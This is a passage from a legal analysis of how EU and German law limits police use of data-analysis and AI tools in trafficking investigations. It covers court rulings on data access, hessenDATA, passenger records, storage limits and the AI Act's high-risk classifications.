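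Mikiver and Siitam criticise the court for not deciding how detailed the underlying statute must be. They read the judgment as allowing a broad statute if the authority gives fuller reasons in each request. Such a statute would be as flexible as Hamburg's general clause, and sellers would find it just as hard to predict.

The company also has to examine the request. According to Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022), a company that hands over data without doing so may breach its own GDPR duties. A marketplace that receives a vague police request should therefore ask for the request's legal basis and scope.

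### When an independent body must approve access

Some records reveal so much that police should not decide alone whether to open them. The leading case, C-548/21, began when Austrian customs officers seized a package containing 85 grams of cannabis (Wahl, 2024, *ECJ Ruled on Police Access to Mobile Phone Data*). Police then took a suspect's phone and twice tried to access it without permission from a prosecutor or court. The suspect learned of the attempts only when an officer testified.

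The CJEU (2024) held that the LED covered the police's attempts to access data on a phone, even though the attempts failed. It refused to restrict such access to investigations of serious crime, since that would leave many other offences unpunished. National law must instead define which factors matter, including the types of offence. The decision in each case depends on how sensitive the data are, how serious the offence is, how the owner is connected to it, and how relevant the data are to proving the facts.

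If access risks a serious interference with someone's rights, a court or an independent administrative body must review the request first. Police must give reasons for the request, and the reviewer must be able to refuse or restrict access. In a justified emergency, the review may take place shortly afterwards.

The case concerned a telephone, but the court stated the requirement for prior review in terms of personal data generally. A director's name in a public register would not trigger that requirement, but several years of a seller's messages and payments might, because they could reveal the seller's habits, movements and relationships, as the data on a telephone does.

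The court also required that reasonable suspicion of a person under investigation be based on objective and sufficient evidence. A high ranking from a network tool would be weak evidence for such suspicion, so in the example investigation police would do better to show the reviewer that the figurines match stolen pieces.

### What marketplaces must do

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the EU's main law on the duties of online platforms. Under Article 30, a marketplace where consumers can buy from traders must obtain each trader's contact details, proof of identity, payment-account details and any trade-register number before letting the trader sell. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete, and must keep it for six months after its contract with the trader ends.

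This should help police link a username to a name, but the duty does not cover private sellers, and most small marketplaces are exempt. It may also not apply to a social network or escort site that only carries adverts, if buyers and sellers make their agreements elsewhere. If the seller in the example investigation is a private seller, the marketplace may have little more than an email address.

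The marketplace may disclose the identity documents to police or other third parties only where the law requires it, for example in response to an order. Article 10 of the DSA sets minimum standards for orders about specific users. The order must state its legal basis, identify the user by an account name or similar detail, and normally explain why the information is necessary and proportionate. It can demand only information that the service already collects and controls. The service must tell the authority whether and when it acted on the order.

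Police must get the power to issue an order from other EU or national law, because Article 10 does not grant it. That law may set stricter rules for messages than for a name. Separate EU rules apply when an authority sends an order to a service in another country.

Article 18 also requires platforms and other services that store users' content to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, without waiting for an order. When a service becomes aware of information suggesting such a crime, it must promptly tell the authorities of the country concerned and provide all the relevant information it has.

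- **Human trafficking** clearly falls under this duty, since the DSA's preamble names it as an example.
- **Drug and firearms trafficking** fall under it when the facts suggest danger to people, as with pills that a seller knows have killed customers, or a gun offered for use in an attack. An illegal sale is not automatically enough.
- **Trafficking in cultural goods and wildlife** usually falls outside it. A looted figurine or an ivory carving can be evidence of a crime without threatening anyone's safety, although threats against a site guard or ranger would change that.

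Article 18 of the DSA does not require platforms to search for offences. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor users and, according to the preamble, the DSA gives platforms no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals. An art-crime unit therefore can't expect marketplaces to report every suspicious antiquity.

### Databases built by charities, universities and vendors

Private groups sometimes know a market better than the police. A wildlife charity may have watched the same sellers for years, and a university may have collected ownership histories from hundreds of auctions. The GDPR applies to their databases about living people, even if they intend to help the police.

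Many of these groups would rely on legitimate interest. To do so, a group must pursue a lawful interest, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that the interests and rights of the people in the database do not outweigh it. A list of stolen objects meets these conditions more easily than a list of suspected thieves, because it needs little personal data and a mistake is less likely to ruin someone's reputation. Legitimate interest is not enough for special categories of data, such as data about sex life, so a charity collecting escort adverts would also need one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

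Article 10 of the GDPR also restricts the processing of personal data about criminal convictions and offences. It is easy to confuse with Article 10 of the LED, which covers special categories of data. A private body may process criminal-offence data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions.

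In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), the CJEU held in 2019 that the restriction extends beyond convictions to information about a criminal investigation or trial, even if the person was never found to have committed the offence. A vendor's file stating that prosecutors are investigating a dealer for smuggling would therefore need authorisation in law. National laws differ on this, so a research database that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

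There is good reason to let private groups pass on what they find. They may be the only witnesses to trafficking that police have no time to monitor, and a victim may trust a charity more than a police officer. Under the GDPR's preamble, reporting a possible crime to the authorities can be a legitimate interest, in an individual case or in several cases about the same criminal act, unless a duty of secrecy forbids the report.

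An organisation that may report a crime to police may not, on that basis alone, give them a permanent data feed. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that a company such as Meta cannot, in principle, justify processing users' data by an interest in helping police detect crime, because that interest is unrelated to its business. An anti-trafficking charity has a better argument, since fighting trafficking is its purpose, but it would still have to show why police need its whole database and not just the records about a suspected network.

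The GDPR covers the charity's disclosure, while the police need their own legal basis under the LED to receive and store the data. The police also can't avoid the limits on scraping by asking a charity to scrape for them. If the police decide what the charity collects and why, they are the controller, and the charity may be only their processor.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR but is not yet law. The EU's national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

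The dispute most relevant to trafficking databases is over the definition of personal data. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for a holder who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This might benefit a university that studied sellers under code numbers while a marketplace kept the key linking codes to names. The Council would keep the current definition and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

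In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), the CJEU accepted in 2025 that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. Neither this ruling nor the Omnibus would help much with a tool that leads police to named sellers, and the Omnibus leaves the Law Enforcement Directive unchanged.

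## What changes when separate datasets are joined and analysed by machine?

Joining datasets that police hold lawfully can interfere further with people's rights, because the combination can reveal things that no single dataset showed. Police therefore need a legal basis for the analysis as well as for each dataset. Analysis that can reveal more about people needs stronger justification.

### The hessenDATA case

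In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. Hesse added a legal provision specifically for the program in 2018. Hamburg copied most of that provision in 2019 but had not used it when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both laws on 16 February 2023.

According to the English version of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), hessenDATA automatically took in three police databases, covering law-enforcement records, day-to-day case files and data kept for future investigations. It also drew on telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and messages between police stations. The platform had no direct connection to the internet, but officers could request outside sources and, with a court order, add data from social networks. Some 2,099 people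 had access. Police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent particular crimes and 2,000 to avert a danger.

The case files contained data on many people who had done nothing wrong, such as witnesses, people who had reported crimes and drivers who had been in accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that none of them was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone whose name entered the system was involved in something.

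Hesse bought the software to join police information held in separate systems that did not work together. The murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU had shown how this separation could hide connections between crimes. The court accepted this aim and agreed that less intrusive methods would not find the same leads as effectively, but it objected to how little the two laws limited the analysis.

### Why a combination needs its own justification

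Detectives have always compared files, and the court saw nothing unusual in that. But purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the comparing, and the hours they had limited what they could learn. Software removes that limit. It can reconstruct a person's movements, habits and relationships, and lead police to suspect someone whom no officer had suspected. The court therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference with the rights of everyone whose data the software uses.

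In the example investigation, no single record connects the dealer in country B to the director in country C. The connection appears only in the joined graph, which might lead police to question the director or search the firm.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the interference begins even earlier, when police merge their databases into a permanent pool. The pool holds data on victims, witnesses and bystanders before anyone runs a search. Botta considers the German laws unconstitutional on this ground alone, because they set no conditions for adding a person's data to the pool and no limits on how long the data stay there. The argument is strong against a platform that keeps a standing copy of every case file, but weaker against a tool that queries each database for one investigation and then discards the results.

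### How data and method determine the intrusion

The court listed features that make an analysis more or less intrusive and left legislatures to choose among them, rather than setting one rule for all software.

A tool intrudes less if it uses only records that the same police force collected, covers only suspects and their close contacts, or requires an officer to add each file by hand. It intrudes more if it takes in whole databases automatically, connects to the internet, or includes data from phone tapping and other covert surveillance. Police must label this surveillance data before the analysis so that the software can exclude it where the law requires. According to evidence at the hearing, neither state was labelling its data.

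How intrusive an analysis is depends as much on the method as on the data. Looking up a known telephone number in several databases is a simple cross-check. In an open search, the software starts without a known lead, looks for statistical anomalies and then searches other datasets for related information. The court considered this much more serious because only the analysis connects a person to a danger. Results that rate how dangerous an individual is are even more intrusive, while a map of crime locations is usually less so.

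A trafficking unit could apply these distinctions to its own tool. Officers who start with figurines stolen from one site and look for sellers who have offered matching pieces are running a fairly narrow search. Ranking every antiquities dealer by betweenness is an open search, even though the formula is simple, because nothing about the individual dealers prompted it.

The court matched the conditions for using a tool to the seriousness of the intrusion:

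| What the analysis can do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, or expose many uninvolved people to investigation | An identifiable danger to a particularly important interest, such as life, physical safety or liberty |
| Less, because the statute restricts both data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly important interest |
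| No more than officers could find out by hand, only faster | Purpose limitation may be enough |

To establish an identifiable danger, police must have specific facts that show what kind of harm may occur within a foreseeable time and that point to people they can identify well enough to target. The danger need not be imminent. General experience, such as knowing that some antiquities dealers handle looted goods, is not enough.

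These thresholds probably affect the five kinds of trafficking differently. Trafficking in people threatens liberty and often physical safety, so it could justify even a powerful tool once facts point to a danger. Firearms and some drug cases could too. A powerful tool is harder to justify for cultural goods, because the court counts valuable property as a particularly important interest only when it is infrastructure or another site vital to society. A unit that wants to prevent sales of looted figurines or ivory would probably have to use a tool with restricted data and methods. The judgment concerns preventive policing. When police investigate a past crime, criminal procedure sets the conditions, usually based on suspicion and the seriousness of the offence.

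Hesse and Hamburg told the court that they did not use their powers to the full and that the technology could not do everything the laws allowed, but the court judged the laws by what they permitted. It declared Hamburg's crime-prevention power void and let Hesse's continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Police had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, expect similar crimes that would endanger people or the state, and give written reasons in each case. They could not use data from phone tapping, undercover officers or similar measures.

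### German law since 2023

The ruling led to more police data analysis laws. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state bills and reports constitutional complaints against two of the new laws. One complaint concerns Bavaria, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, a topic page of the news site netzpolitik.org. According to the same page, the core problem is the secret searching of merged police data, not only the choice of Palantir.

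Two states that changed their laws in November 2025 interpreted the same judgment differently. According to Verfassungsblog's *Patchwork Policing* (2025), Baden-Württemberg sets different rules for different types of data. Police there may regularly analyse case files, including data from witnesses. They may add telephone traffic data, private databases and stored internet material only where an individual case requires it, and may never use data from home surveillance or covert searches of computers. A trafficking unit could therefore add saved marketplace listings to an investigation that requires them, but could not continuously feed listings into the platform's regular data.

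North Rhine-Westphalia restricts only data from home surveillance and covert computer searches, which police may include only if this is essential to avert a present danger to someone's life, body or liberty. Its law also permits self-learning systems and leaves most other limits to internal guidelines. According to Verfassungsblog, this is unconstitutional. The criticism is convincing for any analysis that police run before an identifiable danger exists, because the court required the legislature itself to set the basic limits for such analysis and to exclude self-learning systems. The court did not decide whether the statute must contain the same limits on data and methods when police may use analysis only against an identifiable danger.

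Hesse rewrote its provision, but in 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the text was still unclear about which data, methods and results it allowed. The club also argued that current language models do not meet the legal requirements, because they make too many errors and their results are hard to reproduce and trace. This objection is strongest where a model rates people, and weaker where it only labels names in an auction catalogue, because an officer can check each label against the page. Hesse's Palantir licence is due to end in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026), but a different supplier would face the same constitutional limits.

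In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the court's list, especially the choice of which datasets to include. One likely reason is that any excluded dataset might contain the missing link in some future case. Hesse's ministry made almost the same argument at the hearing, saying that one could never rule out that a record might matter. But that reasoning would justify including everything, so it cannot help a legislature decide what to leave out.

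The federal government has also drafted two sections of the Code of Criminal Procedure, one on biometric searches and one on automated data analysis. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises them for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval. Parliament first debated the government's package on 8 July 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei*, 2026). At a hearing in September, experts' views ranged from support to complete rejection (Bundestag, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*, 2026). On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the analysis powers as planned.

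### What the EU court held about airline passengers

The German judgment binds only Germany, but the CJEU dealt with a similar problem in case C-817/19. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, had challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, which are the booking details that airlines hold, such as names, itineraries, payment and baggage. Under Directive (EU) 2016/681, airlines send these records to a national passenger information unit, which looks for people whom officers should examine more closely. The offences the directive covers include all five kinds of trafficking.

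The CJEU upheld the directive in 2022, but only by reading it narrowly. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), respect for fundamental rights limits the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary. The judgment restricts both ways the unit can search.

One way is to compare passengers with databases. The unit may use only databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have placed under alert, and only in connection with terrorism or serious crime that has an objective link to air travel. It could therefore check passengers against an alert for a wanted smuggler, but not against a list of dealers whom a network tool had ranked highly, unless those dealers were also wanted or under alert.

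The other way is to apply criteria officials have fixed in advance, such as a combination of route, payment method and length of stay. These criteria must target people whom officials could reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. They may not discriminate, directly or indirectly, and officials must review them regularly.

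The court ruled out the use of artificial intelligence in self-learning systems that can change the assessment, including its criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the court inferred this ban from the directive's requirement that criteria be "pre-determined". The court also reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program selected a passenger, the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court.

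An officer must also review every match individually before the unit passes it on. The court pointed to evidence that in 2018 and 2019 this review had found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong. Member states must give reviewers clear criteria, and the reviewer's conclusion prevails if it differs from the automated result. The unit must document the review so that others can check it.

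### How far the reasoning extends

The judgment in C-817/19 concerns air passenger data and does not directly govern trafficking tools. That data covers nearly everyone who flies into or out of the EU, most of whom are under no suspicion. A search for one telephone number from an existing case is much narrower, and little of what the judgment requires seems necessary for it.

The reasoning also applies when a tool scans a whole market. A system that scores every seller on a marketplace also examines mostly innocent people without prior suspicion, and they too have a right to an effective remedy under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Police who use such a system would have good reason to set their criteria in advance and review each result, although no EU judgment has yet required this for marketplace data.

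The objection to self-learning systems does not apply to all machine learning. A police force could train a model on old cases, test it, and freeze it before use. The criteria would then not change without review, although the force would still need to explain the results. A tool that learns from daily use is a harder case. In the ECO-SOLVE wildlife project, analysts' corrections refine the next search. If a police force built a similar system to rank people, it would be risky to treat these corrections as human review, because an analyst who rejects one advert may not know how this changes the weights for thousands of other sellers. A safer design would collect the corrections and have someone test the updated model before police use it.

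The two courts differ on self-learning systems. The German court would allow police to use them with special procedural safeguards, but if the legislature wants to rely on a lower threshold, the statute must exclude them. The CJEU barred them from passenger screening if they can change the assessment without human intervention or review.

### What the LED requires of the analysis

German police must comply with EU law, including the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), as well as German constitutional law, as Pfeffer (2026) points out in a statement on Lower Saxony's police bill. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) notes that police analysis tools will also regularly count as high-risk under the AI Act.

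Training an AI tool can raise a legal problem before the tool analyses any cases. Botta's *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, an expert statement on a Berlin bill, examines the training of AI systems under the LED's rule on purpose limitation. Police who take a witness statement to solve a burglary do not collect it to train software, so they would need to show that training falls within the original purpose or meets the conditions for a new one.

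**Categories of people.** Network analysis makes it harder to keep suspects, victims and witnesses apart, as Article 6 of the LED requires where possible, because a graph treats everyone as a point. In a human-trafficking case, the victim may well have the highest betweenness score, since the recruiter, the driver, the landlord and the customers may all connect through her. A tool that drops the label "victim" when it calculates the score could put her at the top of a list of suspects. The label should therefore appear next to the score, with its date, because people's roles can change. (Europol has its own duty to categorise people.)

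**Storage periods.** The leading case on Article 5's time limits concerns a Bulgarian whom the court calls NG. NG received a suspended sentence for giving false testimony, was later legally rehabilitated and asked the police to remove the entry about the conviction. Bulgarian law let the police keep a convicted person's fingerprints, photographs and DNA until that person died.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-118/22* (2024), the CJEU held that police may not store biometric and genetic data on everyone convicted of an intentional offence with no time limit other than death. According to eucrim's *ECJ Ruling on Right to Erasure of Biometric and Genetic Data*, convicted people do not all pose the same risk, so the law must provide for regular review and let people request erasure once police no longer need the data.

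The CJEU gave police more freedom to store biometric data on 20 November 2025, in a Czech case about a civil servant suspected of a crime (C-57/23). Biometric Update's *EU police can store biometrics with no time limit* reports that national law need not set a maximum storage period if it sets appropriate time limits for review. Protection against indefinite storage therefore depends on how well the reviews are done. A reviewer who extended every entry without looking at the case would in effect recreate the Bulgarian system.

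These cases concern biometric and genetic data, which have stricter protection than a seller's name, but Article 5 applies to all personal data that police process under the LED. Hesse said that regularly synchronising hessenDATA with its source databases helped it meet deletion deadlines. Synchronisation works for copied records, but when a source record is deleted, a tool must also remove from the graph anything the software inferred from that record, including links, and recalculate the scores. In the example investigation, if country D deletes its file on the director, a note in country A that the director is "known to police" should be deleted too.

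**Automated decisions.** Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. Article 11 would clearly apply to a system that automatically froze the accounts of the ten highest-ranked sellers, but it does not apply to a ranking that an officer reads as one lead among several.

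In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a 2023 case about a German credit-scoring company, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. If courts read the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) the same way, a police force could not avoid Article 11's limits on solely automated decisions by having an officer sign every result. Reviewers need enough time and information to disagree with the software, and if a unit's officers never reject a result, the unit should check whether their review is genuine.

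**Discriminatory profiling.** Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin. Removing ethnicity from the database doesn't prevent this, because other fields can act as proxies for it. A model that learns to associate trafficking with adverts in broken English may mostly flag migrant sex workers. A tool for cultural goods could similarly single out dealers with family ties to countries where looting is common. To detect such bias, police need to compare how often the software wrongly flags different groups, which may require handling the ethnicity data they had removed. Article 10 would apply to such a test.

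**Logs.** Under Article 25, police systems must record when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases data. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the reason, date and time and, as far as possible, who was involved. Countries could give some older systems until 6 May 2026 at the latest to comply. A log can show when an officer combined two datasets, but not why the software attributed two usernames to one person, so the tool needs a separate record of the evidence for each link.

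Article 27 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, particularly if it uses new technology. The assessment must describe the processing, the risks and the measures against them. Article 28 requires police to consult the supervisory authority before they start using a new filing system if the assessment shows a high risk that they have not reduced, or if the type of processing is itself high-risk. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to six weeks to give written advice, plus another month for complex cases. A tool that joins police files, scraped listings and company records and then scores people would almost certainly require both steps, and calling it a test would not by itself exempt a pilot on real cases.

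### Why an accurate tool can still be wrong about most people

This invented example shows the effect of searching for something rare. A marketplace has 100,000 sellers, of whom 100 are traffickers. A tool flags 90% of the traffickers and only 1% of everyone else.

- It flags 90 of the 100 traffickers and misses 10.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,900 other sellers, which is 999 people.

The tool therefore flags 1,089 people, of whom only 90 are traffickers. A flagged person has about an 8% chance of being a trafficker, even though the tool's vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When almost everyone is innocent, even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

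Police can improve these odds by narrowing the search first. Suppose an earlier investigation points to 1,000 sellers who handled goods from a looted site, and 50 of them are traffickers. With the same error rates, the tool would flag 45 traffickers and about 10 others, so more than four in five flags would be correct. The German court required specific grounds for a search in order to protect people's rights, but this requirement would also make the results more useful.

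A second check helps too, if it is independent of the first. Another test with the same error rates, applied to the 1,089 flagged sellers, would still flag 81 traffickers and about 10 innocent people. But if both tests rely on the same mistaken company record, the second will repeat the first one's error. An officer who checks a flag therefore needs evidence from outside the graph, such as the original photograph of a stolen piece.

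### Wrong links between sex adverts

The best-known measurements of linking errors in trafficking research come from American sex adverts. They are research results, not reports of European police deployments.

In *Backpage and Bitcoin*, Portnoff, Huang and colleagues (2017) built a classifier that compares the writing style of two adverts to predict whether the same person wrote them. It correctly matched 90% of pairs by the same author and wrongly matched 1% of pairs by different authors. The marketplace example has the same rates, but here they apply to pairs of adverts, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of adverts.

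A hypothetical collection of 10,000 adverts by 500 authors, who wrote 20 each, contains almost 50 million possible pairs, of which only 95,000 have the same author. The classifier would find 85,500 of those and wrongly link about 499,000 other pairs, so only about one link in seven would be right. Police could raise the threshold or also require a shared telephone number, but they would then miss some real connections. Portnoff and colleagues combined writing style with traces of Bitcoin payments to help an analyst narrow the search.

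A wrong link can also affect records beyond the two it joins. If the software correctly joins adverts A and B but wrongly joins B and C, all three end up in one group, along with everything else linked to C. One mistaken match can make two independent sex workers look like an organised network.

More recent models still have this problem. *IDTraffickers* (Saxena and colleagues, 2023) tested authorship models on 87,595 American adverts from 5,244 vendors. When its model searched for other adverts by the same vendor, about 11% of the top results were wrong on average.

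Even these figures do not directly measure whether a model identifies who controls an advert, because Saxena and colleagues used telephone numbers to decide which adverts belonged to one vendor. Nagpal, Miller and colleagues (2017) also had to use substitute labels when they linked about five million adverts in *An Entity Resolution Approach to Isolate Instances of Human Trafficking Online*. Several women may share a telephone for safety or pay the same person to answer calls, while a trafficker may use a new number for every victim. A model's links can therefore match the telephone numbers perfectly and still be wrong about who works for whom. A correct link shows at most that two adverts have the same author, as do any two adverts written by one sex worker.

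## What does the EU AI Act add?

The AI Act adds rules for the software itself. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it classifies as high-risk, and does not regulate most of the rest. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for high-risk police tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act does not give police any power to collect or analyse data. A tool can meet all the Act's requirements and still be unlawful to use if national police law does not cover the analysis.

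The EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under the provider's own name. A deployer uses the system. A police force that buys a network tool is a deployer, and a force that builds its own is both.

### Prohibited, high-risk and other uses

Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so one platform can contain functions in every category. The table applies the Act using the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published this draft for comment in May 2026, and it does not bind the courts.

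| Function | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Copying faces from adverts across the web into a face-recognition database | Prohibited |
| Predicting who will become a smuggler from nationality, travel and contacts alone | Prohibited |
| Ranking people in a network as possible suspects | High-risk |
| Scoring a person's risk of being trafficked | High-risk |
| Judging whether a document in a criminal case is forged | High-risk |
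| Matching photographs of stolen objects | Not high-risk |
| Finding unusual shipping routes or cargo declarations | Not high-risk |
| Translating news articles | Not high-risk, unless it is part of a high-risk system |

### Two bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to a system that helps an officer assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The European Commission says this condition is met where police already have a reasonable suspicion.

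A seller who offers figurines that match photographs of stolen ones gives police such a fact. Critics still worry about the word "solely", because a vendor might add one weak fact to a score that otherwise consists of profiling. If the exception requires reasonable suspicion, one weak fact should not be enough. A system that predicted which dealers, out of all those in antiquities, would turn to smuggling would mostly be scoring people whom nobody suspects.

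The draft is more permissive about customs. Under it, the ban does not cover a system that predicts whether an importer is involved in illicit trade if the prediction uses verifiable information about the goods and the importer's earlier involvement in crime, and a person reviews the result.

Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. A crawler that gathered every face on an escort site for later searches would break this rule. Comparing one missing woman's photograph with adverts to find her is targeted, so the ban does not cover it. It may still count as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk and has additional rules.

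### The high-risk list for police

Point 6 of Annex III lists five police uses as high-risk:

- **(a)** assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- **(b)** lie detectors and similar tools
- **(c)** evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution
- **(d)** assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour
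- **(e)** profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

The list covers systems intended for police and prosecutors, for EU agencies that support them, and for private bodies that act on their behalf. Under the draft, a private body acts on behalf of police if the police delegate work to it or ask for its help in specific cases, but not if it acts voluntarily.

If a charity, on its own initiative, builds a tool to score escort adverts and reports the highest-scoring ones to police, the tool falls outside point 6. The same software would probably be high-risk if police ran it, even though the person in the advert could face the same police visit either way.

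### Four hard cases

A program that only translates news articles, such as one officers use to read foreign newspapers, is not high-risk. The draft lists translation among tasks that do not amount to evaluating evidence, along with data extraction, linking and document searches. But if several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as a single system. A translator that feeds a ranking of suspects would therefore be part of the high-risk tool. This is sensible, because a translator that turned "questioned" into "charged" could move a dealer up the list even if the ranking formula worked correctly.

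Image matching for stolen objects is the easiest of the four cases. The draft lists detecting stolen cultural objects and fine art as a use that is generally not high-risk, and this description fits the Carabinieri's SWOADS system. It also says that matching the marks on a bullet to a database does not evaluate the reliability of evidence, but that checking a painting's ownership papers for forged signatures during a criminal investigation does. An art squad could therefore find a painting with a lightly regulated tool but need a high-risk one to check its papers for forged signatures. The image matcher would also become high-risk if its developer added a score for how likely each seller was to be handling stolen goods.

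Turning on a ranking function can change how a network-graph tool is classified. The draft leaves tasks such as searching a knowledge graph and displaying its links outside the evidence category. But its account of point 6(e) includes systems that single out potential suspects from a larger group and list them, as a RITHMS-type tool does when it ranks dealers for investigators.

The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, but this exclusion probably wouldn't cover a tool that calculates betweenness. Although the formula is ordinary arithmetic, trained models extract the names and propose the links it uses, and the Commission would assess the combination. A vendor would also find it hard to argue that the score measures a position in a network without evaluating a person, because police use it when they think it indicates that person's role in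 the trade.

The draft gives the vendor some support. Under the draft, point 6(e) does not cover a system that links similar crimes into a possible series, because the output does not concern a particular individual, even though the case files describe suspects and victims. It also excludes software that detects suspicious payment patterns, unless the software builds and assesses profiles of individuals. The same reasoning might exclude a graph that highlights an unusual cluster of sales, but it would not exclude one that ranks a named director third. A system that assesses only companies would also fall outside point 6(e), but many antiques dealers are sole traders, whom the draft counts as natural persons.

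Scores for adverts that may show victims are harder to classify, because two examples in the draft suggest different classifications. The first system estimates a person's likelihood of being trafficked from signs such as age, missing documents or control by another person, and the draft classifies it as high-risk under point 6(a). The second flags the sex adverts most likely to involve trafficking, and the draft says it does not evaluate the reliability of evidence.

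The second example only places a vendor's advert scorer outside point 6(c), so the scorer could still fall under another point. Point 6(a) may not fit perfectly, because the draft interprets it as concerning future victims, while police usually want to find people who are already being exploited. Point 6(e) fits better, since the draft says it can cover profiling to identify victims as well as suspects. When an advert shows one person's photograph and telephone number, a score for the advert is in effect a score for that person. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, police would be wise to treat such a tool as high-risk.

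### Why the exemption in Article 6(3) rarely helps

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, if they do not materially influence decisions. An exempt system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decision-making patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment that a person will make. A program that files documents into fixed folders could qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably could not, because the label already influences the assessment.

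The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. A program profiles sellers if it uses their age to estimate how likely they are to be smugglers, but not necessarily if it only sorts a list of them by age.

A system under point 6(e) can never be exempt, because that category consists of profiling. In practice, the same is true of most systems that score someone's risk of becoming a victim or an offender. In a trafficking tool, the exemption is mainly useful for support functions, such as tagging financial documents before an expert checks whether they are genuine.

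A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer because, as the European Commission points out, high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before supplying the system, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration, but lawmakers kept it in a shorter form.

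### Duties of the provider and the police

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, and must train and test it on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. For example, a developer who trained a name-extraction model on auction catalogues would need to check how it performs on handwritten inventories or foreign-language listings if police will use it on those.

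The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give police instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Good instructions would also give the likely share of flagged people who are traffickers, which was about 8% in the earlier marketplace example. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased results distort its later learning.

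For the uses in point 6, providers check their own compliance and do not need an outside assessor, so the police force's own checks before buying are more important.

The police force must follow the system's instructions for use, use suitable input data and monitor how the system works. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. It must assign oversight to trained people who understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily and have the authority to reject a result.

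Before first using the tool, the force must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how and how often officers will use the tool, whom it may affect, what harm it could cause and what the force will do if things go wrong. Because the assessment covers more than privacy, a force using an advert scorer would need to consider whether its scores lead officers disproportionately to migrant women, and what happens to a woman without residence papers when they arrive. Police can reuse relevant parts of the data-protection impact assessment that the LED requires.

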